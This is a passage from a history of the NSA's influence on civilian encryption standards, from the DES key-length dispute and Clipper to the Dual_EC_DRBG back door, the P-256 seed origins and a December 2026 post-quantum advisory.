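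The Bureau had held a workshop on the question in August 1976, recorded in *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (Meissner 1976). The Bureau's own test device would have needed about 17,000 years to try every key, but a million such devices would have finished in about six days. Participants priced a million-chip machine at $72 million and gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance of working by 1990. Much of the gap between $72 million and $20 million comes from the price of a chip. The workshop estimated $50 per chip for this machine, though one group thought mass production could lower that to $10.

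Diffie and Hellman wanted a key of 128 to 256 bits. Engineers from chip companies objected that the existing design was about as much as one chip could hold, and that a longer key might delay the standard by a year or two. Diffie replied that only about a fifth of the circuits depended on the key. The engineers had a reasonable argument against 128 bits, but it doesn't explain why the NSA asked for a 48-bit key.

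In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, settled the matter by building a key search machine with two companies, Cryptography Research and Advanced Wireless Technologies. Cryptography Research described the machine in *DES Key Search Project*. NIST put its cost at about $130,000. The machine needed four and a half days on average to find a key, and it won a public contest that July in 56 hours, after searching roughly a quarter of the keys. The table compares it with Diffie and Hellman's paper design. The times in the table are for trying every key.

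| Key length | Number of keys | $20 million design of 1977 | Machine of 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits (the NSA's request) | 2.8 × 10^14 | 5 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 56 bits (the standard) | 7.2 × 10^16 | 20 hours | 9 days |
| 64 bits (IBM's original) | 1.8 × 10^19 | 7 months | 6 years |
| 128 bits (the critics' minimum) | 3.4 × 10^38 | over 10^19 years | over 10^20 years |

The compromise made DES 256 times easier to search than IBM's original and 256 times harder than the NSA's request. This case is much better evidence of military influence than a policy change that only follows a consultation, because the declassified history gives both sides' opening positions. The Bureau had promised to review the standard every five years. The critics' warning came true, but twenty years passed before anyone publicly broke a DES key. By then banks had built their systems around DES, and replacing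 it was expensive, as the critics had also predicted.

### The stronger tables

The substitution tables raised a different suspicion. At one of the Bureau's workshops, Tuchman said he had changed them to meet a security requirement he had not known about before. IBM would not publish all of its design rules because, it said, the NSA had asked it to keep some of the test findings out of public discussion. Some critics concluded that the NSA had planted a "trap door", a hidden weakness that only it could use.

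Evidence to the contrary came around 1990, when the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The key mixes into both messages identically, so its effect cancels out when the attacker compares them. If a table tends to turn one input difference into one particular output difference, the attacker can predict how the difference will pass through the rounds. When a prediction is correct, the attacker learns something about the key from the encrypted texts.

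*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) disclosed that IBM's team, which had included Coppersmith, knew the attack in 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. For example, of the 32 pairs of inputs with a given difference, no more than eight could produce the same output difference. The best pattern left to an attacker involves three neighboring tables in every second round and has about a 1 in 234 chance of holding each time. Biham and Shamir needed it to hold six times in a row, over twelve rounds, which has a chance of about 1 in 234^6, or 1 in 1.6 × 10^14. The attacker must therefore get the target to encrypt about 160 trillion chosen messages, more than a million gigabytes. Brute force needs more computation, but attackers can do all of it on their own computers.

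It is less clear how much credit the NSA deserves for the tables. Coppersmith describes its contribution only as technical advice and credits IBM's team with the design. Tuchman's remark suggests that at least one requirement came from outside his group, and NIST's history lists the table changes among several that the NSA recommended. At the least, the NSA let strong tables stand when it could have argued against them. The strong tables also make sense alongside the short key, because a cipher that resists clever attacks but not enough hardware protects data from thieves and competitors while leaving it readable to a government that can afford the machine.

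Coppersmith also explained why IBM kept the design rules secret. After discussions with the NSA, the company decided that publishing them would reveal an attack that worked against many ciphers, and so weaken an American advantage over other countries. The secrecy harmed civilians by letting the trap-door theory persist for nearly twenty years and leaving other designers without warning of the attack. Researchers used the rediscovered attack against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Its designers might have strengthened it if IBM had published the rules.

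### The Senate's verdict

In late 1977 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated the NSA's part in developing the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Its staff interviewed people at the agencies, at IBM and in the engineering profession, wrote a classified study, and published a short summary in April 1978. *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) cleared the NSA of the most serious charges, finding that it "did not tamper with the design of the algorithm in any way", had certified that it knew of no mathematical weakness in DES, and had recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds. The committee also found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had "indirectly assisted" with the algorithm's tables. Most of the scientists it consulted thought DES would be safe for at least five to ten years.

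The committee's finding on the key is more revealing than its decision to clear the NSA. It treated the agency's successful argument for a shorter key as advice because IBM had agreed to it. Inman took the same position in January 1979, in the first public speech by an NSA director, when he called the charge that the agency had weakened DES "totally false". Corrigan-Gibbs judges the denial misleading at best. The denial holds up for the tables but is hard to reconcile with the NSA's request for a 48-bit key.

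### Secrecy orders on private inventions

While the argument over DES continued, academic researchers were ending the government's near-monopoly on encryption. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to their publisher, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), warning that articles like theirs might violate arms-export rules. The Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own, but the letter alarmed researchers who learned where he worked. Stanford's lawyer advised Hellman that publishing was legal, but Hellman recalled the lawyer adding that the university could not go to jail for him. That October, Hellman presented his students' papers himself at a symposium at Cornell University to keep the students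 out of legal danger.

The government had a firmer legal tool for patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must impose a secrecy order when the head of a defense agency believes that disclosing an invention would harm national security. The inventor then gets no patent and may not disclose the invention. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) found that the Patent Office could not overrule an agency's opinion, that no court had reviewed whether an order was appropriate, and that between 4,100 and 5,100 orders were in force at any time over two decades. Inventors could claim compensation, but they had filed only 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders. The Act applied to people who had never worked for the government, as did the atomic energy law's rule on Restricted Data.

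In the spring of 1978, at the NSA's request, the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on two inventions developed outside classified research. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed a device that generates streams of key bits. Carl Nicolai of Seattle had invented a voice scrambler with William Raike, a mathematician at the Navy's postgraduate school, and two others. Time reported that the scrambler would cost about $100 and that its inventors had refused the NSA's offers of research contracts and then consulting work.

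NSA experts disagreed about Nicolai's device. According to a declassified NSA article, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), the research office and the office that protects American communications both opposed secrecy. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, pointed out that so many similar systems were already public that it was too late to keep the technology secret. The office that intercepts foreign communications wanted a secrecy order. Inman chose to "err on the side of national security" and requested one. No civilian official had the power to weigh the two sides.

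Both orders were lifted within months. The one on Davida's device had been lifted by mid-June, as Higher Education Daily reported in *Universities, Researches Make Little from Patented Inventions* (1978). The university had not used the formal appeal procedure. In *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978), Bremer attributed the reversal to steps the Milwaukee administration had apparently taken through its contacts. Private inventors seldom have a university to intervene for them. The order on Davida's device may have been improper from the start. The House committee read the 1951 Act to mean that when a federal agency has a property interest in an invention, only that agency may request secrecy, and the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, had helped fund Davida's work.

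Secrecy orders continued after the 1978 dispute. The Federation of American Scientists (2014) counted 5,520 in force in September 2014, on inventions of all kinds.

### Review before publication

Inman had initially wanted a new law. His lawyers drafted a bill to create a federal board that could restrict sensitive cryptologic information for up to five years, with prison terms for violators, but neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted to pursue it. Inman then met faculty members in California. In his 1979 speech, he called for a dialogue between the NSA and researchers and warned that uncontrolled publication could seriously harm the country.

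The American Council on Education, a university association, used National Science Foundation money to convene the Public Cryptography Study Group. In 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publishing them, and that a five-member board with a minority from the NSA handle disputes. Hellman, the agency's best-known critic, voted in favor, while Davida opposed any restraint on academic work.

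The system lasted about ten years, and the NSA asked for few changes. In one case the agency helped Shamir get a secrecy order lifted. Inman recalled that the arrangement "fell apart" as uses for encryption multiplied. The system may have had little effect on what researchers published because the NSA showed restraint, because authors did not submit their most sensitive work, or because there was little worth suppressing. The surviving accounts are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

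The NSA could influence research more quietly through grants. The National Science Foundation sent it proposals on cryptography for technical review, and the Senate committee suggested discussing whether the NSA should join the foundation's peer-review process. In 1979 Leonard Adleman, one of the three inventors of the RSA public-key cipher, applied for a grant, and the NSA offered to fund the work instead. Adleman feared that the agency would classify his results, protested, and eventually got the civilian grant. An earlier proposal from his co-inventor Ron Rivest had passed review because, in the words of the NSA's history, it was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". The remark suggests that at least some people in the agency saw review as a chance to stop research as well as judge its quality.

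Inman has since changed his mind about the priorities. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments adopted strong encryption more slowly than he had feared, and that today he would ask how quickly researchers could make it available to protect American companies' secrets. Hellman also has regrets, and says that during the dispute he followed his ego and did not try to weigh both sides.

### The fight over civilian computers

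Until 1984 the NSA relied on persuasion, personal ties and patent law to influence civilian encryption. A 1977 directive from President Carter left encryption for national security with the NSA and made the Commerce Department responsible for protecting other unclassified information. President Reagan ended that division of responsibility on September 17, 1984, with National Security Decision Directive 145.

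The White House directive *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) made the Defense Secretary the government's "executive agent" for the security of its telecommunications and computer systems, and the NSA director its "national manager". The director had authority to "review and approve all standards, techniques, systems and equipments" in the field. The Bureau of Standards, which had previously asked for the NSA's advice, could now issue computer security standards only with the approval of a steering group of senior officials. The national security adviser chaired the group, which included the Defense Secretary and the director of central intelligence.

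Below the steering group, a committee chaired by an assistant secretary of defense would write operating policy. Of the 21 offices with a voting representative, eight belonged to the Defense Department, the armed services and defense agencies, while the Commerce Department had one vote. Defense officials lacked a majority, but they also ran the meetings, the NSA supplied the permanent staff, and the Defense Secretary carried out the committee's decisions. In the terms of the worked example in the first section, they held part of the power to draft as well as a block of votes.

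NSDD-145 covered "sensitive, but unclassified" information whose loss could harm national security, and directed officials to encourage private companies to protect such data too. It went beyond classified files on the grounds that an adversary could piece together a secret from scattered unclassified information. That argument has no obvious limit, since almost any records might be useful in combination. In 1986, the NSDD-145 SSSG's *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* extended the category to information about other government interests, including economic and financial data. The White House withdrew this policy in March 1987 after protests in Congress.

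The directive had defenders outside the Pentagon. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, told a House subcommittee that it was a positive step and broadly in line with the subcommittee's recommendations (*The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies*, 1985). When Congress considered a bill to return civilian standards to the Bureau, GAO noted in *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) that the directive already addressed much of the bill's purpose. The NSA's director, Lieutenant General William Odom, opposed the bill. He and other defenders of the directive argued that protecting classified and unclassified computers posed much the same technical problems, that the NSA had the expertise, and that a second center at the Bureau would duplicate its work at public expense.

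Supporters of the bill, led by Representative Jack Brooks of Texas, replied that civilian agencies and businesses had different needs. Banks worry mostly about people altering their records, while intelligence agencies worry mostly about people reading them. Supporters also argued that writing standards requires open work with industry, which the Bureau had done for two decades and the NSA had not. Above all, they doubted that a habitually secretive agency should decide how to protect information that the public had a right to see. Database companies told Congress that defense and intelligence officials had visited them to ask about foreigners' access to unclassified material. Bankers also objected that the NSA wanted to replace DES, a published algorithm in which they had invested heavily, with algorithms of its own design.

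Congress mostly sided with the critics. The Computer Security Act of 1987, which Reagan signed in January 1988, made the Bureau responsible for security standards for unclassified federal computer systems and left military and intelligence systems to the Defense Department. The law required the Bureau to draw on the NSA's technical advice where appropriate. It also created an advisory board with a chairman and twelve members, at least one of them from the NSA. The NSA had lost its veto over civilian standards, but on paper its role was larger than in 1973 and far smaller than in 1984.

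Both sides' arguments about expertise were partly right, as DES had already shown. The NSA knew about attacks that nobody in the universities had discovered, but it also wanted a key short enough for it to break. A civilian agency that relied on the NSA's advice would get both its expertise and its preference for weaker encryption, and could not easily tell them apart without experts of its own. The Computer Security Act of 1987 gave the National Bureau of Standards the authority to refuse the NSA's advice but not the staff to judge it. Congress also left open how closely the two agencies should work together, and they settled that between themselves in a 1989 agreement.

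## Shared control of encryption standards and its aftermath, 1989 to 2026

In March 1989 the acting director of NIST, as the Bureau was now called, signed a memorandum of understanding with the NSA's director, Vice Admiral William Studeman. The memorandum set up a Technical Working Group of six federal employees, three from each agency. Before NIST could disclose a new technique for protecting sensitive civilian data, the group had to check that it was consistent with national security.

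Each agency had three members, so neither could outvote the other. If they disagreed for sixty days, either could take the matter to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and from there it could go to the President. NIST could not act until the dispute was settled. Congress had ordered consultation, but this rule came close to requiring concurrence, because NIST now needed either the NSA's agreement or a ruling from the Secretaries or the President.

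The rule also favored the side that could tolerate delay, because a veto protects whatever policy is already in force, as the worked example in the first section showed. In 1989 the government had no civilian standard for public-key cryptography, and the NSA, whose work includes reading foreign messages, had little reason to want one soon.

GAO, Congress's auditor, warned a House subcommittee that May that the agreement might undercut the responsibilities Congress had given NIST. In 1994 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, concluded that the agreement seemed to give the NSA much more authority than the Act had. The practical case for the agreement was staffing, since NIST could hardly have judged a new cipher alone. In 1987 the Bureau's computer security program had about 16 people and $1.1 million a year, while the NSA's unclassified program had some 300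 people and $40 million.

### The Digital Signature Standard

The working group's first major task was a standard for digital signatures. To sign a message, the signer uses a private key to compute a number from it, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the number belongs to that message and that signer. RSA, the best-known public-key method, could do this and also encrypt a secret key so that two strangers could start a private conversation.

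NIST's members wanted an algorithm that could both sign and encrypt messages, and RSA was the obvious candidate. The NSA offered a design that could only sign, and gave its reasons in a highly classified paper. A signature-only standard suited an agency that intercepts messages, since it would authenticate civilian traffic without helping to encrypt it. GAO's investigation and a lawsuit by Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a civil liberties group, later revealed these details.

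In August 1991 NIST proposed the NSA's design as the Digital Signature Standard. Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, suggest that high licensing fees may also have been part of the reason the agency was dissatisfied with the patented RSA algorithm. They note that the agency's algorithm closely resembled an earlier method by the mathematician Claus Schnorr. RSA's backers, they add, accused the agency of hiding a back door in the NSA's algorithm, but nobody has found one.

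The public comments were mostly hostile, but they led to one real improvement. The draft fixed the size of its main public number at 512 bits, which critics thought too small, and NIST raised the maximum to 1,024. NIST adopted the standard in May 1994, five years after the working group began. By then much of the software industry had settled on RSA, so the NSA's hold over the official standard did not extend to the market.

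Another weakness of the design was that anyone who could guess a signer's random numbers could steal the private key. Each signature uses a fresh secret random number, *k*. If *h* is a digest of the message, *x* the private key and *r* a public number derived from *k*, the signature contains *s* = (*h* + *xr*)/*k*, with the arithmetic done modulo a public prime. Anyone who learns *k* can therefore compute *x* = (*sk* − *h*)/*r*. A signer who uses the same *k* for two different messages reveals it, because both signatures have the same *r* and subtracting one equation from the other gives *k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/(*s*₁ − *s*₂).

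### The Clipper chip

On April 16, 1993, the White House announced a more ambitious plan. The NSA had designed a telephone chip, called Clipper, that would encrypt conversations well but let the police decrypt them. Its cipher, Skipjack, had 80-bit keys, so a brute-force search would take about 17 million times as long as for DES. The algorithm was classified, but five outside experts, including Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's work on DES, examined it for the government and found no significant weakness.

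The way in relied on a procedure called key escrow:

1. The manufacturer gave each chip a serial number and a secret 80-bit unit key. It split the unit key into two parts, either of which was useless alone, and deposited them with two agencies, NIST and a division of the Treasury.
2. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a temporary session key.
3. Each chip encrypted the session key with its own unit key, added its serial number and a 16-bit checksum, and encrypted the whole package again with a "family key" common to all the chips. It then sent the package ahead of the conversation.
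4. The receiving chip refused to work unless the checksum was right, which was meant to stop users from leaving the package out.
5. Police with a wiretap order used the family key to read the serial number, asked the two agencies for their parts of the unit key, recovered the session key and listened.

The government argued that strong encryption would spread anyway and, without such a scheme, would make court-ordered wiretaps useless. Critics, including civil liberties groups, computer companies and most professional cryptographers, objected to the secret algorithm and to the executive branch holding everyone's keys. American manufacturers doubted that foreign customers would buy a telephone that Washington could unlock. Because the scheme was voluntary, a careful criminal could buy something else. NIST received 320 comments on the proposed standard, two of them supportive, and approved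 it in February 1994.

A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could forge these packages. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random packages until one passed. At 38 milliseconds per try, this took about 42 minutes on average. The other phone would accept the forged package, but the police would find nothing useful inside it.

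The flaw was embarrassing, but customers had already rejected Clipper. The Justice Department bought about 9,000 of the telephones, and few private buyers followed. Clipper shows a limit of military influence over a civilian standard, because NIST could give the NSA's design official status but could not create demand for it. The NSA was not solely responsible for Clipper. The Federal Bureau of Investigation wanted to preserve wiretaps, and the White House made the decision. The advisory board that Congress had created in 1987 raised concerns but had no power to block it.

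In 1997 NIST instead invited cryptographers anywhere to submit a replacement for DES. In 2000, after about two years of public attacks on the candidates, it chose a design by two Belgians. The design became the Advanced Encryption Standard, which has keys of at least 128 bits and protects much of the world's data. The NSA reviewed the finalists and later approved the winner for top-secret information. The 1989 agreement was still in force, so the agreement alone did not make a standard fail. But the working group's power came from reviewing techniques before the public saw them, and in this contest every design was public from the start.

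### A random number generator with a hidden key

Software makes its secret keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can predict the keys. In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four random number generators. The NSA had supplied one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, which was hundreds of times slower than the others.

Dual_EC_DRBG uses an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with *x* and *y* coordinates and a rule for adding two points to get a third. Multiplying a point by five means adding five copies of it. Multiplication is quick, but cryptographers knew no practical way to recover the multiplier from the product on a large curve.

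The standard fixes two points on the curve, *P* and *Q*, as public constants. The generator holds a secret number, its state. At each step it multiplies *Q* by the state and outputs most of the *x* coordinate of the product. It also multiplies *P* by the state and keeps the *x* coordinate of that product as its next state. An outsider who sees the output cannot recover the state.

But suppose that whoever chose the constants knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. If the state is *s*, that person can recover the point *sQ* from the output and multiply it by *d* to get *dsQ*, which equals *sP*. The *x* coordinate of *sP* is the next state, so they can compute everything the generator will produce from then on.

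A small curve illustrates the trick. It consists of the zero point and the 18 solutions of *y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 2 modulo 17. Let *Q* be (5, 1) and the hidden number *d* be 3, so *P* is (10, 6).

| Step | Secret state | Public output | What the holder of *d* = 3 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 16 | Finds the point (16, 13), triples it to get (5, 16), and reads off the next state, 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | Predicted this output; triples (9, 16) to get (3, 16), so the next state is 3 |
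| 3 | 3 | 10 | Predicted this output too |

Picking the mirror-image point (16, 4) in the first step gives the holder the same *x* coordinate and so the same answer. Anyone could find *d* by trial on a curve this small, but the real curve has about 2²⁵⁶ points, and finding *d* from *P* and *Q* would have taken around 2¹²⁸ operations. The real generator drops 16 bits of each *x* coordinate, but the attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities and see which one predicts the next output. Many internet protocols send some random numbers unencrypted and then use the same generator to make a secret key, which gives an eavesdropper everything the attack needs.

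Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft demonstrated the problem at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They found that about 32 bytes of output was enough to identify the generator's state. They said nobody could rule out that the weakness had been planted, because the NSA had not explained where *Q* came from, but they did not accuse anyone of planting it.

In 2004 John Kelsey, who worked on the standard at NIST, asked Don Johnson, a contractor, where *Q* had come from. Johnson replied that *Q* could have been generated in a way that outsiders could check, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and would not let him discuss it publicly. The standard described how users could generate their own constants, but government laboratories would certify only products that used the NSA's. NIST kept the generator in the standard after Johnson's reply and again after the 2007 warning.

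In September 2013 *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) recounts that the NSA had a $250-million-a-year program to, among other things, "influence policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies", and that the press reports gave Dual_EC_DRBG as an example. The *Times* quoted an internal memo in which the NSA boasted that it had become the sole editor of the international version of the Dual_EC_DRBG standard.

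NIST advised against using the generator within days, dropped it from a draft revision in April 2014, and finished the withdrawal in June 2015. By then it was in widespread use. RSA Security had made it the default in a popular toolkit, and Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the company $10 million under a contract that included setting this default. RSA Security denied knowingly adopting a flawed generator. In 2015 the NSA's research director, Michael Wertheimer, said it was regrettable that the agency had not dropped its support for the generator after the 2007 warning.

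Nobody outside the NSA has produced the number *d*, so the evidence for a back door remains circumstantial, though most cryptographers consider the matter settled. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, states as fact that the NSA inserted one.

The network equipment maker Juniper used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls with its own *Q*. In 2012 an intruder replaced that *Q* with another, presumably one whose hidden number the intruder knew. Juniper did not disclose the tampering until December 2015. The NSA's design relied on only the NSA being able to exploit such a weakness, but an attacker needed only to change one constant.

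Dual_EC_DRBG is the clearest case in this history of a defense agency using a civilian body's standard for its own purposes, and here the NSA's role clearly caused the result. The other three generators went through the same process without trouble, and NIST had no reason of its own to want a slow fourth generator.

### The 2014 review

NIST asked its outside advisory committee to investigate, and the committee recruited seven experts, including Ronald Rivest, an inventor of RSA, and the computer scientist Edward Felten. In its July 2014 report, the committee concluded that NIST may ask for the NSA's advice but must be able to assess it and reject it when necessary. The committee urged NIST to hire more cryptographers, work more closely with outside researchers, and seek changes to any requirement for dealing with the NSA that hindered independent standards.

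Felten's assessment was harsher. He counted two warnings that should have led NIST to remove Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2006 researchers showed that its output was measurably not random, and a year later Shumow and Ferguson described the possible back door. Both times, Felten wrote, NIST deferred to the NSA's wish to keep it. Part of the reason was that NIST had few specialists in elliptic curves and relied on the NSA's, a weakness the Computer Security Act had left in place.

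In March 2016 NIST published new procedures for developing encryption standards, committing itself to openness, public comment, and acknowledgment of the NSA's contributions. The law still required NIST to consult the NSA. The new procedures shaped how NIST ran its next big project, a public contest for encryption that could withstand a quantum computer.

The NSA still had a strong influence on the agenda. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, recalls in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that in 2005 the NSA urged users to move from RSA to elliptic curves. Ten years later it advised those who had not moved to save their money and prepare for quantum-resistant algorithms instead. No standards for such algorithms existed, so NIST started its contest, which produced its first results in 2024.

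### The price in trust

Distrust soon spread to algorithms with no known flaw. In June 2013, the month of the first Snowden reports, the NSA published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for small devices such as sensors. It then proposed them to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where national delegations vote.

Researchers published dozens of analyses, and none broke either cipher in full. But delegates from several American allies, including Germany, Japan and Israel, were wary and asked the NSA to explain its design choices in more detail. Some found the answers evasive. The NSA withdrew the weakest versions in 2017 and in April 2018 the delegates rejected the rest.

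Another ISO committee put both ciphers into a standard for radio tags the same year. But the developers of Linux, the operating system inside most phones and servers, removed Speck months after adding it. Google, which had planned to use Speck to encrypt cheap Android phones, designed a substitute. If the ciphers were sound, as the analyses suggest, then the distrust caused by Dual_EC_DRBG delayed encryption for the owners of small devices.

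The latest dispute concerns ML-KEM, a method from NIST's contest that lets two computers agree on a secret key. Engineers can use it alone or in a "hybrid" with an older elliptic-curve method, in which case an attacker has to break both to recover the key. CNSA 2.0, the NSA's rules for the systems that handle the government's most sensitive information, requires ML-KEM, and the agency had long recommended against hybrids as unnecessary complexity.

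Since April 2025 a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's protocols, has been arguing over a specification for using ML-KEM alone in TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. Governments have no seats at the IETF, but anyone may join its mailing lists, including NSA employees, and the chairs of a working group decide whether it has reached "rough consensus". The chairs found consensus to take up the specification. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer and longtime critic of the NSA, appealed, complaining that the chairs had conflicts of interest but did not step aside, and that an official at first refused to consider the substance of his case. The same official later reviewed the matter and agreed with the chairs.

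When the chairs asked for final objections in February 2026, 22 people filed them, according to a list Bernstein compiled. The chairs then put a revised draft through another round, which closed on July 8. The draft's opponents argued that the hybrid is better in every way that matters. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Lee (2026) wrote that the hybrid adds 32 bytes and under a millisecond of computing.

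One participant in the *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* thread replied that such points affect which option to use, not whether to publish a specification for people who want the other one. The draft tells implementers to weigh both options, and the IETF's registry does not recommend ML-KEM alone for general use. Dukhovni (2026) quoted another participant as saying that "not trusting the NSA and friends is not a technical argument".

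That last point is correct but inconclusive. Outsiders cannot make a technical argument against a flaw that only one agency knows about. From 2004 to 2007, they could point to little in Dual_EC_DRBG besides its slowness and an unexplained constant. On the other hand, academic cryptographers designed ML-KEM in public, and nobody has shown that the NSA influenced its mathematics.

The NSA's leverage in this dispute comes mainly from its purchasing rules, because companies that sell to national security agencies need a specification that meets those rules. Bernstein began a series of blog posts on the subject in October 2025 by asking whether an attacker could "simply purchase standardization of weakened cryptography". He published the ninth post, *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026), on cr.yp.to in August 2026. The distrust has also damaged the working group's process. When an NSA employee's first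 message to the group's list supported the draft, some opponents took it as proof of vote-packing. Gutmann (2026), a computer scientist in New Zealand, wrote that the IETF does vote, whatever it calls the procedure, and that both sides had tried to stack the result.

### The innocent seeds

Suspicion of the NSA can also be wrong. In 2000 NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, including P-256, that secure much of the web. The NSA had generated the curves by a method that should have reassured people. For each curve, the NSA ran an arbitrary number, the seed, through a scrambling function called SHA-1 and used the result to set the curve's shape. Nobody can control the output of such a function, so nobody can use it to build a curve of their choice.

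The loophole is that someone can try many seeds. If the NSA knew of a secret weakness affecting, say, one curve in a billion, it could have tried billions of seeds until one produced a weak curve, then published that seed as though it were arbitrary. The NSA never explained where its seeds came from. In 2005 ECC Brainpool, a German-led group, showed how to avoid the question by deriving its seeds from the digits of π and *e*.

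Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician responsible, recalled scrambling a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but could not remember the exact words. He died in 2023. People spent years guessing at the sentence, and Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, organized a reward for finding it.

According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), published on October 16, the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that comes with most computers, not from a sentence. An internal version of the company's AI model Claude found this in under half an hour. The NSA had used the clock time as the generator's starting value. P-256 came from a run begun at 01:52:34 Greenwich time on August 16, 1997, and used the 1,842nd candidate seed. Valsorda wrote his own program, got the same seeds, and paid the reward, as he reports in *The NIST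 Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

The NSA had too few options to plant the kind of weakness that critics had feared. Bernstein and his colleague Tanja Lange had described a way to aim for a hypothetical class of weak curves, but it required a choice of about 10²¹ seeds (70 bits). The years 1997 and 1998 contain 63 million seconds. Even if the NSA had been free to start its generator at any of them and then pick any of the first 16 suitable curves, it would have had about a billion options (30 bits), a trillion times too few.

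The method yields about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published. Valsorda found no good explanation for the gaps, but he allowed for them in the 16.

Few specialists had been worried. Koblitz and Menezes had argued in 2015 that the NSA was unlikely to have known of a weakness that everyone else had missed for so long. But the theory appealed to the wider public, and Valsorda thinks it harmed confidence in sound encryption. One sentence in the standard about the clock would have prevented a quarter-century of speculation. Without it, civilians could not tell the harmless curves from the harmful Dual_EC_DRBG, because the NSA had supplied the constants for both without explanation.

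### The warning of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, less than seven weeks after the good news about P-256, the NSA (2026) advised the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. It wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use. The same day, the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office stated jointly that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's advice.

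Sabin (2026) pointed out in *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings* that the NSA did not say which companies had made the discoveries or which algorithms they affect. Experts therefore had to infer the threat from a technical advisory that tells operators which algorithms to look for. The list includes every elliptic curve except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026) concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Schneier (2026) read the list the same way in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* and later added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, as cryptographers use the word.

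Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the same list would have appeared even without a new attack. The advisory's text is consistent with both readings. But the joint statement confirms that there is a discovery. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a report in The Register that British officials have confirmed it too.

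The advisory accepts hybrids, against the NSA's earlier advice, which bears on the argument at the IETF. Valsorda thinks this is because hybrids are the most widely available post-quantum option, and he takes it as a sign that the agency's old objection was about simplicity, not about keeping a weakness open. The evidence for hybrids is mixed. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that on November 30 Anthropic published an attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM that is far too slow to use but left the company "somewhat less confident" in it over the long run. That favors keeping a second algorithm, although in the most common hybrid the second algorithm is a 256-bit elliptic curve.

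NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, has said much less than the NSA. It had settled only in October on a timetable that retires RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 (Ivezic 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*). Late on December 3 it posted a short statement promising a faster schedule and expressing confidence in its post-quantum standards. The statement names no algorithm, and Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that it does not seem to address the private disclosures. He understands that the experts who were briefed are sworn to secrecy, and he says the most useful technical information so far has come from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

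Holding back details of an attack makes sense while banks and websites are still exposed to it, and a civilian agency might have done the same. The NSA's role is clearer in whose needs the advice serves. Bellovin points out that the agency wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or longer, so it worries about adversaries who record messages now to decrypt them decades later. Most people have no such secrets. The NSA addressed its advisory to those who do, but it is also the most detailed guidance that everyone else has.

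Soghoian also asks whether the NSA found these weaknesses earlier and kept them for its own use. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. If the agency did, the companies and governments now rushing to replace their encryption could have started years ago.

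## Votes on exports, research papers and software flaws, 1995 to 2026

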